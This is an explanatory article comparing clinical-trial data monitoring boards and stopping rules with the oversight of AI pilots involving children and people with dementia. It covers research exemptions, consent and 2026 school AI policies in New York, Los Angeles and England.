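# Independent monitoring and stopping rules for AI pilots with vulnerable people

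## What do monitoring boards and stopping rules do in a clinical trial?

A clinical trial tests a treatment on people, usually by comparing patients who receive it with patients who receive the existing treatment or a placebo. A large trial can run for years, and its results build up long before the last patient finishes. A monitoring board, also called a data monitoring committee or a data and safety monitoring board, is a small group of outside experts who review those results during the trial and recommend whether it should continue, change or stop. Each planned review of the results before the trial ends is called an interim analysis. A stopping rule is set in advance and defines which results should lead to a pause or a stop.

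Schools, hospitals and care services now try out AI systems on children, patients and people who depend on others. Harm may be visible in the results before a study ends, but the people running the study often have reasons to continue. Medical researchers have worked on this problem since the 1960s.

### Why outsiders review the results

A trial's sponsor, which may be a drug company, a university or a government agency, starts the trial and is responsible for it. The investigators, mostly doctors, enrol the patients and carry it out. They can fairly assign treatments at random only while there is real uncertainty about which is better, a condition called equipoise. Equipoise depends on informed medical opinion as a whole, so it can hold even when a single doctor has a hunch. DeMets, Furberg and Friedman explain in *Monitoring Committees* that a trial has to begin in equipoise but might not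 remain so. If one group does much better or much worse than the other, the uncertainty disappears, and continuing would mean knowingly giving some patients the inferior treatment, so someone has to check the results before the trial ends.

Investigators and sponsors are badly placed to review a trial's interim results. A company stands to gain or lose money on the outcome, and a researcher may have spent a decade on the idea behind the drug. Knowing the interim results can also change how honest people behave. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, describes this danger in its guidance for sponsors, *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006). An investigator who has seen an early trend may recruit different patients or watch existing ones differently. A sponsor may have a good reason from outside the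 trial to change the main outcome measure halfway through, but if it has seen the interim results, it knows which choice would favour its product, and nobody can later determine how much that knowledge influenced the decision. The FDA also warns that people who know the results may reveal them through their facial expressions.

Early results can also be wrong. *Data monitoring committees* (Fleming, DeMets and colleagues, 2017) mentions a trial in which a breach of confidentiality spread misleading interim results so widely that the researchers could not complete it. Such breaches are rare but hard to repair, because patients and doctors who think they know which treatment is better stop enrolling or abandon the randomly assigned treatment.

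The separate monitoring board originated in the Coronary Drug Project, a US trial of five drugs in 8,341 people who had survived a heart attack. In 1967 a committee led by Bernard Greenberg advised the National Heart Institute that such trials should have a board of senior scientists from outside the trial and a procedure for stopping early. The project's investigators continued to see outcomes as they accumulated until April 1968, when its Policy Board recommended withholding the data from them and having a separate safety committee review it.

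### One review, from report to decision

Before the first patient enrols, the board and sponsor agree on a plan for early stopping and a charter that sets out the board's meetings, who may attend them and what data the board will receive. DeMets and colleagues report that boards in long trials typically meet every six to twelve months, or whenever a set number of patients have enrolled or events have occurred.

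Much of what the board reviews is adverse events. An adverse event is any harmful occurrence during the study, whether or not the treatment caused it, and it is serious if it involves death, danger to life, hospital admission or lasting damage. The definition leaves cause aside because a single case usually can't show it. The FDA gives the example of a diabetes drug trial. People with diabetes already have more heart attacks than other people, so no doctor can tell from one patient's heart attack whether the drug was to blame. The drug comes under suspicion if heart attacks become more frequent in the group taking it but stay at the usual level in the comparison group. A few kinds of event, such as a sudden loss of certain white blood cells, are so typical of drug reactions that a single case is enough to raise concern, but for all others the board needs to compare rates in both groups.

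For the review, a statistician first prepares a report in two parts. The open part pools all patients and covers the running of the trial: recruitment, dropouts, and late or missing data. The closed part gives outcomes and adverse events separately for each group. The FDA prefers a statistician from outside the sponsor who has no say in changes to the trial. It concedes that the older arrangement, in which the trial's own statistician reported to the board, mostly worked well, and that this person usually knows the trial best.

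Representatives of the sponsor and the lead investigators join the board for the open session. They go through the open part of the report, answer questions and pass on news from other studies. Nobody discusses results by treatment group. The visitors then leave, and the board meets in closed session with only the statistician. Fleming and colleagues see an advantage in also starting the meeting with a closed session, because it makes clear that the board is in charge.

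In the closed session the members compare the groups, but specialists disagree about whether they should know which treatment each group received. A textbook on field trials, LibreTexts' *Data and Safety Monitoring Board*, recommends labelling the groups by code and revealing the treatments only if the members find a difference worrying, so that their expectations do not bias them. The FDA recommends giving boards the actual assignments, and the expert panel behind the Fleming paper considered withholding them potentially dangerous to participants. The case for giving boards the assignments is stronger, because a board has to weigh each treatment's harms against its benefits and should react sooner to extra heart attacks among people taking a new drug than among those taking the old one. With coded groups it can do neither properly. A common compromise is to print the report with codes, in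 case someone loses a copy, and send members the key separately.

The members may finish with an executive session, without even the statistician. They then send the sponsor a recommendation. Most often it is to continue as planned, and the written report can be a single sentence. Short of stopping the trial, the board may recommend any of these:

- excluding a group of patients who seem to be at particular risk
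- lowering the dose
- telling participants about a newly found risk and, in some cases, asking for their consent again
- suspending enrolment until an uncertainty is resolved.

When a monitoring board asks for a change, it gives the sponsor only the data needed to make a reasonable decision, because the trial may well continue.

The monitoring board's role is almost always advisory, so the sponsor decides whether to act on its recommendations. The FDA repeats this point in its draft guidance, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024). If the sponsor accepts a change, it or the investigators must inform the ethics committees and, where required, the regulator.

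Under the procedure in the LibreTexts chapter, investigators report serious events to the board without waiting for its next meeting. They report every death immediately and have a few days to report any other serious event that they think the treatment probably caused. The chair consults the other members, who can ask for an investigation or, in an extreme case, a pause.

### How the board differs from other overseers

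A trial has several overseers, which are easy to confuse. The ethics committee (in the United States, an institutional review board) approves the study before it starts and keeps that approval under review. The regulator receives safety reports and later decides whether the product can be sold.

| Body | When it acts | What it usually sees during the trial | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics committee | Before the start, then at intervals | Study plan, consent form, news of risks; no results by group | Approve the study at its site, or act if the study is no longer acceptable |
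| Sponsor | Throughout | Pooled data and reports of individual adverse events | Change, continue or stop the trial |
| Monitoring board | At each interim analysis, and when serious events occur | Results and adverse events by group | Recommend |
| Regulator | Before, during and after | Safety reports, sometimes the charter; rarely interim results | Question the plan, demand reports, decide on approval |

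A trial with an ethics committee may still need a monitoring board because the two bodies see different information. A trial at fifty hospitals may have many ethics committees, each responsible for its own site, and none of them could spot an excess of heart attacks in one group. The board can see the excess but cannot order anyone to act on it. An ethics committee may act on the board's recommendation, which gives participants some protection if the sponsor ignores it, but the committee normally hears of the recommendation from the sponsor or the investigators.

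### Three reasons to stop

A board may recommend ending a trial early because the treatment is doing harm, because it is clearly working, or because the trial is unlikely to give an answer.

The FDA considers weaker evidence sufficient for stopping a trial because of harm than for stopping it because of benefit. Researchers want to be very sure before they announce that a drug works, but few people want to prove beyond doubt that it injures patients. The FDA makes an exception for a treatment that also appears to be effective. Doctors may then need a precise estimate of the harm to weigh it against the benefit, and the trial may have to continue to provide one.

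To stop a trial early for benefit, a board needs compelling evidence. Estimates vary widely when few patients have finished, and each additional look at the data raises the risk of mistaking luck for a real effect. Statisticians therefore set stopping boundaries, which are values the results must cross at each interim analysis to justify stopping. The FDA treats these boundaries as guidelines. If a drug crosses the boundary for benefit just as a new side effect is emerging, the board may reasonably continue the trial.

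A trial is called futile when it has little chance of answering its question. Recruitment may be too slow, too many patients may have stopped taking the drug, or the two groups' results may be so similar that more data would be unlikely to show a difference. Continuing would expose people to risk and discomfort to learn very little. DeMets and colleagues add a related case, in which another study has already settled the question.

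Even with stopping rules, a monitoring board still faces the hardest choice, which is when to stop a trial. If the trial stops at the first bad sign, doctors may find the evidence too thin to change what they prescribe, and the participants will have taken their risks for nothing. If it continues, more of them may be hurt. DeMets and colleagues point to the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's statement of research ethics, which puts the well-being of participants above the interests of society, but they admit that boards often struggle to apply this principle.

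### When a trial needs a board

Every trial needs a plan for monitoring safety, but most do not need a monitoring board. Boards cost money and complicate the work, and in 2006 the FDA advised sponsors to reserve them for trials whose interim results might make it unethical to continue, trials with a specific reason to fear harm, large and long trials at many sites, and trials with fragile or vulnerable participants, such as children, the very old and people of diminished mental capacity. It considered boards usually unnecessary for early studies, including pilot and feasibility studies, unless the risk was unusually high or the investigator also made the product. Under this advice, a small pilot of an AI tutor or a care-home chatbot would have less need of a board because of its size and stage, but more need because its users are vulnerable and the developer often helps run it.

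FDA guidance is a set of recommendations and is not binding. The 2006 text is still in effect. A 2024 draft is meant to replace it, but a July 2026 copy of the FDA's page for the draft describes it as neither final nor in effect, and the FDA's *Newly Added Guidance Documents* lists no final version among documents issued up to 20 October 2026. The draft reflects how far boards have spread beyond trials of deadly diseases. Under the draft, ethics committees "should" ask whether a trial has a board if serious illness is possible or vulnerable people take part, whereas under the 2006 text they "may appropriately" ask. AdvaMed, a trade association of device makers, objected that the draft seems written for drug trials and overlooks trials without a comparison group, according to RAPS's *Industry advises practical fixes for new FDA guidance*. The objection matters for any pilot that gives the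 new system to everyone at once.

FDA rules require a monitoring board in only one case, which the electronic Code of Federal Regulations lists under *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research*. Researchers may enrol people in a life-threatening emergency who cannot consent, such as unconscious victims of cardiac arrest, if an ethics committee finds that the study meets strict conditions. These include an independent monitoring board, as well as consultation and public disclosure in the communities concerned. The board's outside scrutiny replaces some of the protection that people would have had if they could refuse to take part.

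Funders can require more than the regulator does. Since 1998, the US National Institutes of Health has required boards for multi-site phase III trials, the large late-stage tests of a treatment, according to the CTSA Collaborative DSMB Workgroup's *DSMB Training Manual* (2018). The World Health Organization's 2005 list of trials that should have a board includes studies involving vulnerable populations.

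Not every trial needs a full board. In *Data and Safety Monitoring*, Morain, O'Rourke and colleagues describe a choice between a board, a single independent monitor and a written plan under which a member of the study team does the monitoring. The choice depends on the risk, the vulnerability of the participants, and the size and complexity of the study. According to the training manual, the lead investigator can report on a small study of minimal risk, while a study that needs outside oversight but not a committee gets a safety officer. A single monitor may also suit a short trial, since one that enrols its patients in a few weeks may be over before a board can meet. If a short trial is risky enough to justify a board, the FDA suggests planning pauses so that the board can review the results of one group of participants before the next group enrols.

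## When is an AI pilot treated as research, and who counts as vulnerable?

The protections of a clinical trial apply to research, but schools, hospitals and care homes can also introduce AI as ordinary practice. For example, a school can try an AI tutor by joining a university study or by buying licences itself, and its pupils use the same software either way. In the study, an ethics committee will usually review the plan first and may ask how the researchers would notice harm. If the school buys the tutor itself, it still has its ordinary duties on privacy and child safety, but no outside committee has to approve the plan or see the results.

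### Where research begins

In the United States, the main rules are called the Common Rule because many federal departments share them. The *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), published by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". This definition depends on the project's purpose, not on the risk to the people involved. A school district that tries an AI tutor in six schools to decide whether to renew its own contract can argue that it is not doing research. If it plans from the start to publish lessons for other districts, it probably is. Calling the project a pilot does not determine whether it is research, because a service programme may include research under the rule.

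The Common Rule is also limited to research that a federal department conducts, supports or regulates. A company-funded study of the company's own AI tutor may fall outside it, although a university partner may choose to apply the same standards.

Where the rule applies, the ethics committee must find that the risks are reasonable, that vulnerable participants have additional safeguards and, when appropriate, that the plan provides for monitoring the data to keep participants safe. Morain and colleagues explain that researchers write this monitoring plan into the study protocol, which the committee approves. The committee can later suspend a study linked to unexpected serious harm. If an organisation classes its pilot as ordinary practice, it therefore avoids the process in which a monitoring board is usually set up, and the committee cannot suspend the pilot.

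Health care has a similar route around review. Hospitals often class projects to improve their own services as "quality improvement", which exempts the projects from the federal research rules. In England the Health Research Authority, which oversees research ethics committees in the health service, separates research from "service evaluation" by asking whether a project assigns people at random, departs from accepted care or aims at findings that apply elsewhere. Companies have even more freedom. They routinely show different versions of a product to different users, and *The Ethics of Online Controlled Experiments (A/B Testing)* contrasts these tests with academic research, where protecting participants is the norm.

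Some changes have to be exempt from research review, because teachers change their lessons every week and teaching would stop if a committee had to approve each change. But the present line between research and ordinary practice discourages schools from finding out whether a change does harm. *Terracotta*, a paper on software for classroom studies, points out that a teacher who tries something new is running an uncontrolled experiment, and that the students face the same risk of inferior teaching as they would in a controlled one. A school that adds a comparison group and a plan to publish faces more review, even though it has made harm easier to detect. Governments often skip the comparison too. According to BMJ's *Unnatural experiments* (2019), most evaluation of health programmes happens after a government has introduced the programme to everyone at once.

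### Children and the exemption for schools

HHS has extra rules for research with children. An ethics committee can approve a study of minimal risk if parents give permission and children who are old enough actively agree, which is called assent. Failing to object does not count as assent. A study with more than minimal risk must normally offer the child a direct benefit or, if the added risk is small, be likely to produce important knowledge about the child's condition.

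Much school research falls outside these rules because the Common Rule exempts studies of "normal educational practices" in ordinary educational settings. The exemption applies to children and covers most research on teaching methods, including methods for special education. It applies only if the practice is unlikely to harm students' opportunity to learn required content or the assessment of their teachers.

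Whether an AI tutor qualifies is debatable. Fresno State's *Educational Settings Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), written for the university's own researchers, describes normal practices as established teaching methods and curriculum content. A new kind of tutor hardly fits that description, though it may in two years if enough schools have adopted it by then, even without studying it. The condition about learning is also hard to apply, because the study is often meant to find out how the tutor affects learning. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which students given generic chatbots did worse.

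A more serious gap is that the condition mentions only learning and the assessment of teachers. An AI tutor could teach algebra well and still respond badly to a pupil who confides that she is hurting herself. A careful committee might decide that software that invites pupils to confide in it is not a normal educational practice, but the text does not require the committee to consider this.

A second exemption could affect social care. It covers projects that a federal department runs or supports to study public benefit or service programmes, provided the department lists them publicly before they start.

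### Adults who cannot consent

For adults who cannot decide for themselves, the Common Rule relies mostly on a representative whom state or local law allows to consent on their behalf. In England, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 sets more detailed rules for research that would need a person's consent if they were able to give it, except for trials of medicines, which are regulated separately. Such research is unlawful without approval from a recognised ethics committee. It must concern the condition that impairs the person, or its treatment, and the researchers must have grounds to think that they could not do it as well with people who can consent.

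The study must also either offer the person a benefit in proportion to its burdens, or seek knowledge about the condition with negligible risk and no significant intrusion. Researchers must consult someone who cares about the person and is not paid to do so, usually a relative. If this consultee advises that the person would have refused, the person cannot take part. During the study, researchers must stop doing anything the person appears to object to, even if the only indication is a sign of resistance, unless it protects the person from harm or pain.

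Some AI pilots meet these conditions more clearly than others. A study of a chatbot designed to calm people with dementia is clearly related to their dementia. The link is weaker for a tool that transcribes staff conversations for the care records, even though it may record the same residents.

If the home buys the chatbot as part of its service, staff follow a different part of the Act. They must act in the resident's best interests, consider her wishes and consult her family where practicable. These duties protect her, but they depend on the judgement of staff whose employer has just chosen the product, and no committee reviews their decisions.

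### Two accounts of vulnerability

Most research rules identify vulnerable people by group. The Common Rule gives children, prisoners, people with impaired decision-making and people with economic or educational disadvantages as examples of those vulnerable to coercion or undue influence. Such a list is easy to apply, as when a school identifies children by their dates of birth, but it is crude because it treats everyone in a group alike and misses vulnerable people outside those groups.

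In her 2009 article *Elucidating the Concept of Vulnerability: Layers Not Labels*, the Argentine philosopher Florencia Luna proposed an alternative to labelling whole groups as vulnerable. She argued that people acquire layers of vulnerability from their circumstances. A woman is not vulnerable simply because she is a woman, but she has one layer of vulnerability if her country denies reproductive rights and another if she is poor. A layer can disappear when her situation changes. In later work, Luna gave priority to layers that trigger others.

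A 14-year-old girl's school gives her class an AI tutor. Under the group account, she and the boy at the next desk are both children, so in a non-exempt study each needs a parent's permission and gives their own assent. Both also depend for their marks on the teacher who assigned the tutor, a layer of vulnerability that makes it hard to refuse. Looking for layers also reveals differences between them. She is behind in mathematics, so she is less likely to notice a wrong explanation, and she is lonely and talks to the tutor late at night. The school could remove some of these layers by offering the same homework on paper, having a teacher check the tutor's explanations and switching it off in the evening.

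A care home resident with dementia belongs to a listed group if the illness has impaired her decision-making, but a diagnosis alone does not establish that. English law presumes that she has capacity and requires it to be assessed for each decision. She may be able to agree to a chat about music but unable to understand that the device keeps a recording. Her layers of vulnerability could include forgetting that the voice is a machine, relying on staff to turn it off and having no visitors. The lack of visitors deserves attention first, because there may be nobody else from outside the home to notice that the device upsets her.

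The weakness of Luna's approach is that it relies on someone to identify the layers of vulnerability, and a provider keen on its pilot may find very few. Group membership is a better trigger for outside review because it is harder to dispute. Layers are more useful once review has been triggered, for deciding what to monitor and what to change.

Protection can also go too far. The 2024 version of the Declaration of Helsinki recognizes that vulnerability may be fixed or may change with context, and it tells researchers to weigh the harm of including vulnerable people against the harm of excluding them, since exclusion can worsen existing disadvantages. But research with people in particularly vulnerable situations must address their own health needs, and researchers should include them only if the research cannot be done with a less vulnerable group or if exclusion would deepen the disparity.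 The Declaration covers medical research, but the same reasoning applies to schools and social care. For example, a company that tests a companion device only on healthy 70-year-olds and then sells it to dementia units shifts the risk to people nobody studied.

### Consent when everyone gets the tool

A patient in a drug trial can refuse the drug while the patient in the next bed takes it. A pupil can't so easily refuse a tutor around which the teacher has planned the lesson, and a resident cannot refuse a microphone in the shared lounge except by leaving the room. "Opting out" may therefore mean several different things:

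- the person uses the tool, but researchers do not receive their data
- the person does the same work or gets the same care without the tool
- the tool stays on for everyone else, but staff disable recording or another feature for that person
- the person moves to a class or room without the tool.

Only the second and fourth come close to refusing the tool itself, and both can put the person who refuses at a disadvantage. The Common Rule requires consent forms to promise that refusal brings no penalty or loss of benefits, but a pupil who works alone with a worksheet while the class talks to the tutor may feel penalized.

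An ethics committee can waive consent for a minimal-risk study if the study would be impracticable without the waiver and the waiver does not harm participants' rights or welfare. MacKay and Chakrabarti go further in *Government Policy Experiments and Informed Consent*, arguing that a government experiment needs no consent if the institution behind it has a right to rule over that area of policy and the data collection does not violate anyone's autonomy. A state school that compares two tutors might meet the first condition, since it already decides how children learn mathematics, but collecting the children's private conversations could fail the second. A private care home has a weaker case for skipping consent, because it provides a service and has no authority to govern its residents. Part of this argument does not arise under the European Union's AI Act, which sets consent rules for real-world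 testing of certain high-risk systems.

### Why people object to comparisons

Public reaction may discourage organisations from setting up a comparison group. The education company Pearson gave different schools different versions of its mathematics and computing software, two with encouraging messages and one without. The test drew public criticism, though few people would have minded if every student had received the messages. Students who saw no messages attempted more problems than those who did.

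Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, looked for this pattern in 16 studies with 5,873 people. Each participant read about and judged only one decision, which was to impose policy A on everyone, impose policy B on everyone, or assign people to A or B at random to see which worked better. In the first study, a hospital director wanted to remind doctors of safety precautions. On a scale from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate), people rated printing the precautions on doctors' badges 3.93 on average and putting up posters 4.35, but comparing the two only 2.74. Health professionals reacted similarly. The effect appeared in most of the other settings tested, including teachers' well-being, though not for basic income.

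Some of the objectors may have had good reasons. In the four experiments where Meyer and colleagues classified comments, 18% of those who read about a comparison complained that nobody had asked or told the people affected, compared with fewer than 1% of those who read about an imposed policy. The researchers call this inconsistent, because consent was absent in both cases, but they agree that it is often reasonable to insist on consent before imposing an untested policy. If the complaint is sound, it is a reason to ask for consent more often when a school or care home introduces a tool for everyone, but it does little to show that comparing two tools is worse.

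Another reply, from Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) in *Experimentation Aversion*, is statistical. If some people dislike A and others dislike B, both groups will dislike an experiment that includes both. The researchers reanalysed seven of the scenarios and found that people rated the experiments about the same as the worse of the two policies (3.48 against 3.44). The researchers also thought the hospital scenario was unfair, because only the director who runs the experiment appears to withhold a life-saving reminder from some patients.

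Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, addressed the statistical point by having 1,955 people judge two policies and an experiment comparing them. In four of five scenarios, the experiment still scored below the policy each person liked least, and 24% of participants objected to the experiment but to neither policy. However, 37% ranked the experiment best.

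People's choices may differ from what they say is moral. In *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025) asked Germans about two ways of encouraging poor households to replace old refrigerators. Only 39% said experimenting was the most moral choice. In a separate group, whose votes could decide what happened to 200 real households, 72% chose to experiment. *The E-Word* (Fischer, Grewenig and colleagues, 2023) found that 75% of Germans surveyed wanted school reforms tested on a small scale before being introduced nationally. A school that explains its comparison openly probably has less to fear than the first studies suggest.

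### Ethics review at 19 universities

The trial by Li and colleagues, released in November 2026, shows how review can work when many institutions try AI at once. It covered 7,200 students in 55 classes over three terms. Instructors designed their own AI tools, such as practice tutors and simulated clients, and the researchers randomly assigned classes to use them immediately or a term later.

All 19 universities had ethical approval. The University of Michigan's ethics committee reviewed the study for Michigan and ten other universities that agreed to rely on it. The remaining eight, including one in Hong Kong and one in India, did their own reviews. The Common Rule generally requires a single committee for the US part of a federally funded study at several institutions. This trial had no federal money, so the universities could choose either arrangement.

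Everyone in a class had access to the tool, and consent covered only the use of data for research. On average, 79.4% of students in a class consented, but in a quarter of classes 60% or fewer did. Instructors removed the individual scores of students in AI classes who had not consented, but still supplied class averages that included everyone. Individual scores from classes without the tool did not depend on consent. Such a limited opt-out is easier to defend for university students than for 14-year-olds.

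The ethics protocol also required instructors to test their tools before students used them. One instructor found the tool's answers too inaccurate, had no time to improve them and did not release the tool. Li and colleagues do not mention a monitoring board in their account of the ethics review.

Learning, measured mostly by supervised paper exams, improved by 0.32 standard deviations in the analysis of individual students and by 0.26 in the analysis of classes. The typical gain in randomised trials of school programmes is about 0.10. The estimates are imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for individual students from 0.06 to 0.59. The researchers excluded courses where students could have used AI in the exam, a decision they made only after registering their plan. The exclusion was sensible because those exams would have measured the AI's work along with the students'. Engagement and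 satisfaction showed no detectable change.

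## How do schools pilot AI now, and what makes them stop?

On 2 September 2026 the two largest school districts in the United States announced that they would bar most or all of their pupils from using generative AI, software that produces text, images or speech on request. New York City's ban covers younger pupils and allows five pilots in high schools, while Los Angeles's covers every grade. England, by contrast, had hired companies to build AI tutors for pupils aged 13 to 15.

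None of the three school programmes has a published charter or stopping rules, so the details of who reviews results and what could end a programme come from announcements, policy pages and press reports.

| | New York City | Los Angeles | England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who uses the AI | Up to 50,000 high school pupils in pilots, plus pupils covered by exceptions | No pupils on district devices | Pupils in Years 9 and 10 at the suppliers' partner schools |
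| What officials plan to measure | Evaluation plan still in development | Screen time and app use | Effects on learning |
| Who sees results along the way | School system staff, perhaps with an advisory coalition | District staff; later families, teachers and the board | No outside group named |
| What would stop or change it | "Results" and feedback, with no threshold | No stated condition for lifting the block | Evidence that it "does not work" |
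| Who decides | Mayor and chancellor | Administrators imposed the block; the elected board will consider a lasting policy | Government |

### New York's change of course

New York had banned AI before, blocking ChatGPT on school devices in January 2023, but by May the school system's chancellor had decided to embrace it (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*).

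On 24 March 2026 the system published draft guidance that sorted uses of AI into green, yellow and red. Teachers could use AI to brainstorm lesson plans (green) but could not let it grade, discipline or counsel pupils (red). Almost all use by pupils was yellow, which left the decision to individual teachers. BetaNYC's *NYC's DOE AI Ban?* (2026) reports that an advisory council that included Google and OpenAI informed the draft, but that the system did not let its own data privacy working group comment before release. BetaNYC is a civic technology group whose director served on the mayor's transition team.

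Parents had been petitioning for a two-year pause since the previous October, and the draft led a majority of the City Council to endorse a pause. The draft drew about 6,500 comments. In June the chancellor, Kamar Samuels, admitted that it had "missed the mark" and postponed the final version.

The city replaced it with a one-year moratorium on generative AI for pupils from 2-K (classes for two-year-olds) through eighth grade (when most pupils are 13). The moratorium covers nearly 600,000 children, about two-thirds of the school system, according to *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026). Companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or confidant, are banned in every grade.

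The city also said it would remove more than 38 products or switch off their AI features, including those of Amira, a tutor that listens to children read aloud. It did not publish the list at first. Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026) reports that officials had admitted earlier in the summer that they had little hard data on how much AI the schools were using. The effects of the moratorium will be hard to determine without a record of what pupils used before September.

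The moratorium on AI exempts assistive technology for pupils with disabilities, which the law often requires schools to provide, and tools that pupils learning English need. These exceptions are sensible, since a child who types with eye-tracking software cannot do without it. But the city has announced an evaluation plan only for the high school pilots, so the effects on the pupils who depend most on software may go unstudied.

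### The five high school pilots

New York City Public Schools allows at most 50,000 high school pupils to take part in its AI pilots, in no more than five classes per school, and a trained educator must always supervise. Any high school may apply, and each pupil may be in only one pilot. The district's policy page lists how much each tool is expected to be used, which it calls "dosage", a term borrowed from medicine.

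| Tool | What pupils do with it | Expected use per pupil |
|---|---|---|
| Quill | Read closely and support claims with evidence | 15 minutes a week |
| Edia | Practise mathematics with step-by-step coaching | 20 minutes a week, never as homework |
| Brisk Teaching | Work through activities that the teacher sets up | 20 to 40 minutes a week |
| Playlab | Use and examine AI apps made for an assignment | 45 minutes a week, with two assignments a term |
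| Intel AI-Ready Schools | Develop AI projects for community problems | One class period a week |

The mayor's announcement presented most of these times as maximums, while the policy page lists them as examples. A maximum works only if someone records the minutes and acts when a class goes over. Mayor Zohran Mamdani also told reporters that none of the programs were chatbots (transcript, *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels*, NYC Mayor's Office, 2026). However, Playlab lets pupils talk directly to chatbots that run on models such as Claude and Gemini, according to Vital City's *What a Better Public School AI Policy Would Look Like* (2026), an essay by a researcher who has studied education technology for more than two decades. Playlab therefore needs closer monitoring than a program that marks grammar exercises.

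The mayor described the tools as "rigorously vetted". The school system's formal approval process checks data privacy and security, so a tool can pass and still give a distressed 15-year-old bad advice. According to the policy page, the process does not yet cover bias, fairness or whether a tool teaches anything. Officials also chose tools that, in their view, leave the thinking to the pupil.

Samuels promised "real monitoring built in from day one". In early October, about three weeks into the school year, the policy page still said that the school system was developing "a limited evaluation plan". The Vital City essay urges the city to publish its outcomes, data plans and research partners. For Quill, it suggests starting with observers, who could check whether pupils really use it for 15 minutes a week and whether they think about the exercises or just click through them. Researchers could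 then compare reading scores with those of similar classes without Quill, and pupils' essays from 2027 with essays on the same assignment from 2023.

The comparison with similar classes is the best of these ideas. Essays from 2023 and 2027 would differ even without the pilot, because many more pupils now have AI at home. Even a good comparison may show little difference, since 15 minutes a week comes to only nine hours over a 36-week school year. All of these measures concern use and learning, so counting harmful events would need a separate system.

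Parents with a concern can currently go to the principal, the school's leadership team or the local education council. BetaNYC found no formal complaint or appeal process, and no public directory of the tools in each school. If the same tool upset one pupil in Queens and another in the Bronx, each principal might hear of only one odd incident, while a monitoring board would see both reports.

The nearest thing to a board is the Technology in Schools Coalition, made up of pupils, educators, parents, elected officials, advocates, union representatives and experts. Samuels said officials would study the results with the coalition, but its defined task is to advise on policy and deliver a report in April 2027. By then the pilots will have run for most of the year, so the report can help next year's pupils more than this year's. Mamdani said the city would extend or amend the policy according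 to "the results that we are seeing" and feedback from schools, but he did not say which results would end a pilot early.

### Los Angeles: a block that surprised the board

Until this year, pupils in Los Angeles aged 13 and over could use approved AI tools once they had completed a lesson on digital citizenship. In June 2026 the elected school board voted unanimously to limit screen time. The resolution set no limits on AI but created a committee to recommend a policy.

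At the committee's first meeting, on 2 September, the district's chief academic officer and its head of technology explained that pupils could no longer use any generative AI on district devices. Dale (2026) reports in *LAUSD students barred from AI use in a surprise to school board* that the block covers an estimated 378,000 pupils and that the board members present had not known about it. Parents who had come to demand a moratorium changed their speeches at the podium to thank the district.

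*LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* (Blume, 2026) reports that senior administrators imposed the block on their own authority, in the spirit of the screen-time vote. Kelly Gonez, who chairs the committee, had believed that last year's rules still applied. Another member, Nick Melvoin, did not oppose the block but was uneasy that the decision "didn't really come from the board". A district spokesperson told K-12 Dive that the restriction would stay while the district reviewed instructional use and safeguards. No one cited an incident or test result that had prompted it.

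If an AI tutor started giving children dangerous advice, a district should not have to wait for the next board meeting to stop it, and Los Angeles showed that a district can cut off access for every pupil at once. But an emergency stop normally comes with a reason and prompt notice to those in charge. In Los Angeles, the board and many parents learned of the shutdown by chance. An official who can stop a programme without telling anyone could presumably restart it the same way.

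The district enforces the block with web-filtering software, which also records app use "to the second". Officials plan to share these records with families, teachers and the board. The records can show whether the block works on district devices, but not whether pupils learn more without AI. The committee is scheduled to meet until April 2027 and will send its recommendations to the board by the end of the school year.

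A school ban also stops less than the end of a drug trial does. When a trial ends, patients usually lose access to the experimental drug, but a pupil can go home and open a chatbot on a phone. Los Angeles has no policy on AI use on personal devices, though its filter still works when a pupil signs in with a school account. Even on school machines, AI is hard to separate from other software, because common programs such as Canva and PowerPoint now contain generative features, experts told Education Week (2026). Kelly Clancy, who leads a New York parents' group, calls giving up on bans for that reason "a lazy argument." She is right that a partial ban can still reduce exposure, but schools then see less of the use that remains.

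### England's AI tutors

The UK government set a delivery date for England's AI tutoring programme before trials began. In January 2026, in *450,000 disadvantaged pupils could benefit from AI tutoring tools*, it promised to make AI tutors available to schools by the end of 2027, after trials that would begin "later this year". The 450,000 figure counts pupils on free school meals who might eventually use the tools, not pupils in the pilot. In January it covered Years 9 to 11, but by April the government was using the same figure for a programme limited to Years 9 and 10.

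The pilot is much smaller. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's tender, *AI Tutoring Tools Pioneer Programme*, required each supplier to bring three or four partner schools with at least 500 pupils in Years 9 and 10 between them. With eight suppliers, that makes 24 to 32 schools and at least 4,000 pupils in the two year groups, though not all of them have to use the tools. At least three of each supplier's schools must have an above-average share of pupils on free school meals. They must also have satisfactory inspection results and no unresolved safeguarding issues involving the education department. Starting in well-run schools is sensible, but a tutor that is safe there may be less safe where staff are too busy to follow up a warning. More schools, including some in poorer areas, could join from September 2026.

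In April the government invited bids for up to eight contracts of £300,000 each, in *Edtech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools*. Reports disagree about how many companies are involved. Computer Weekly's *Six companies selected as AI tutoring development partners* leaves out two because the government's publicity covered only the British firms: Eedi, ElevenLabs, Learn Anything, Medly AI, Pearson and Zero Gravity. Kenney's *Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE* lists all eight, including Google and Flint. Google has since left, according to Schools Week's *Google no longer helping government develop AI tutoring tools for schools*. The government said it moves to the next suitable supplier when it cannot agree terms, and Google did not comment. The other seven companies were still on the list.

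Kenney reports that the eight would share £2.88 million equally, or £360,000 each. That is exactly £300,000 plus the United Kingdom's 20% value added tax, which probably explains the whole difference between the two figures.

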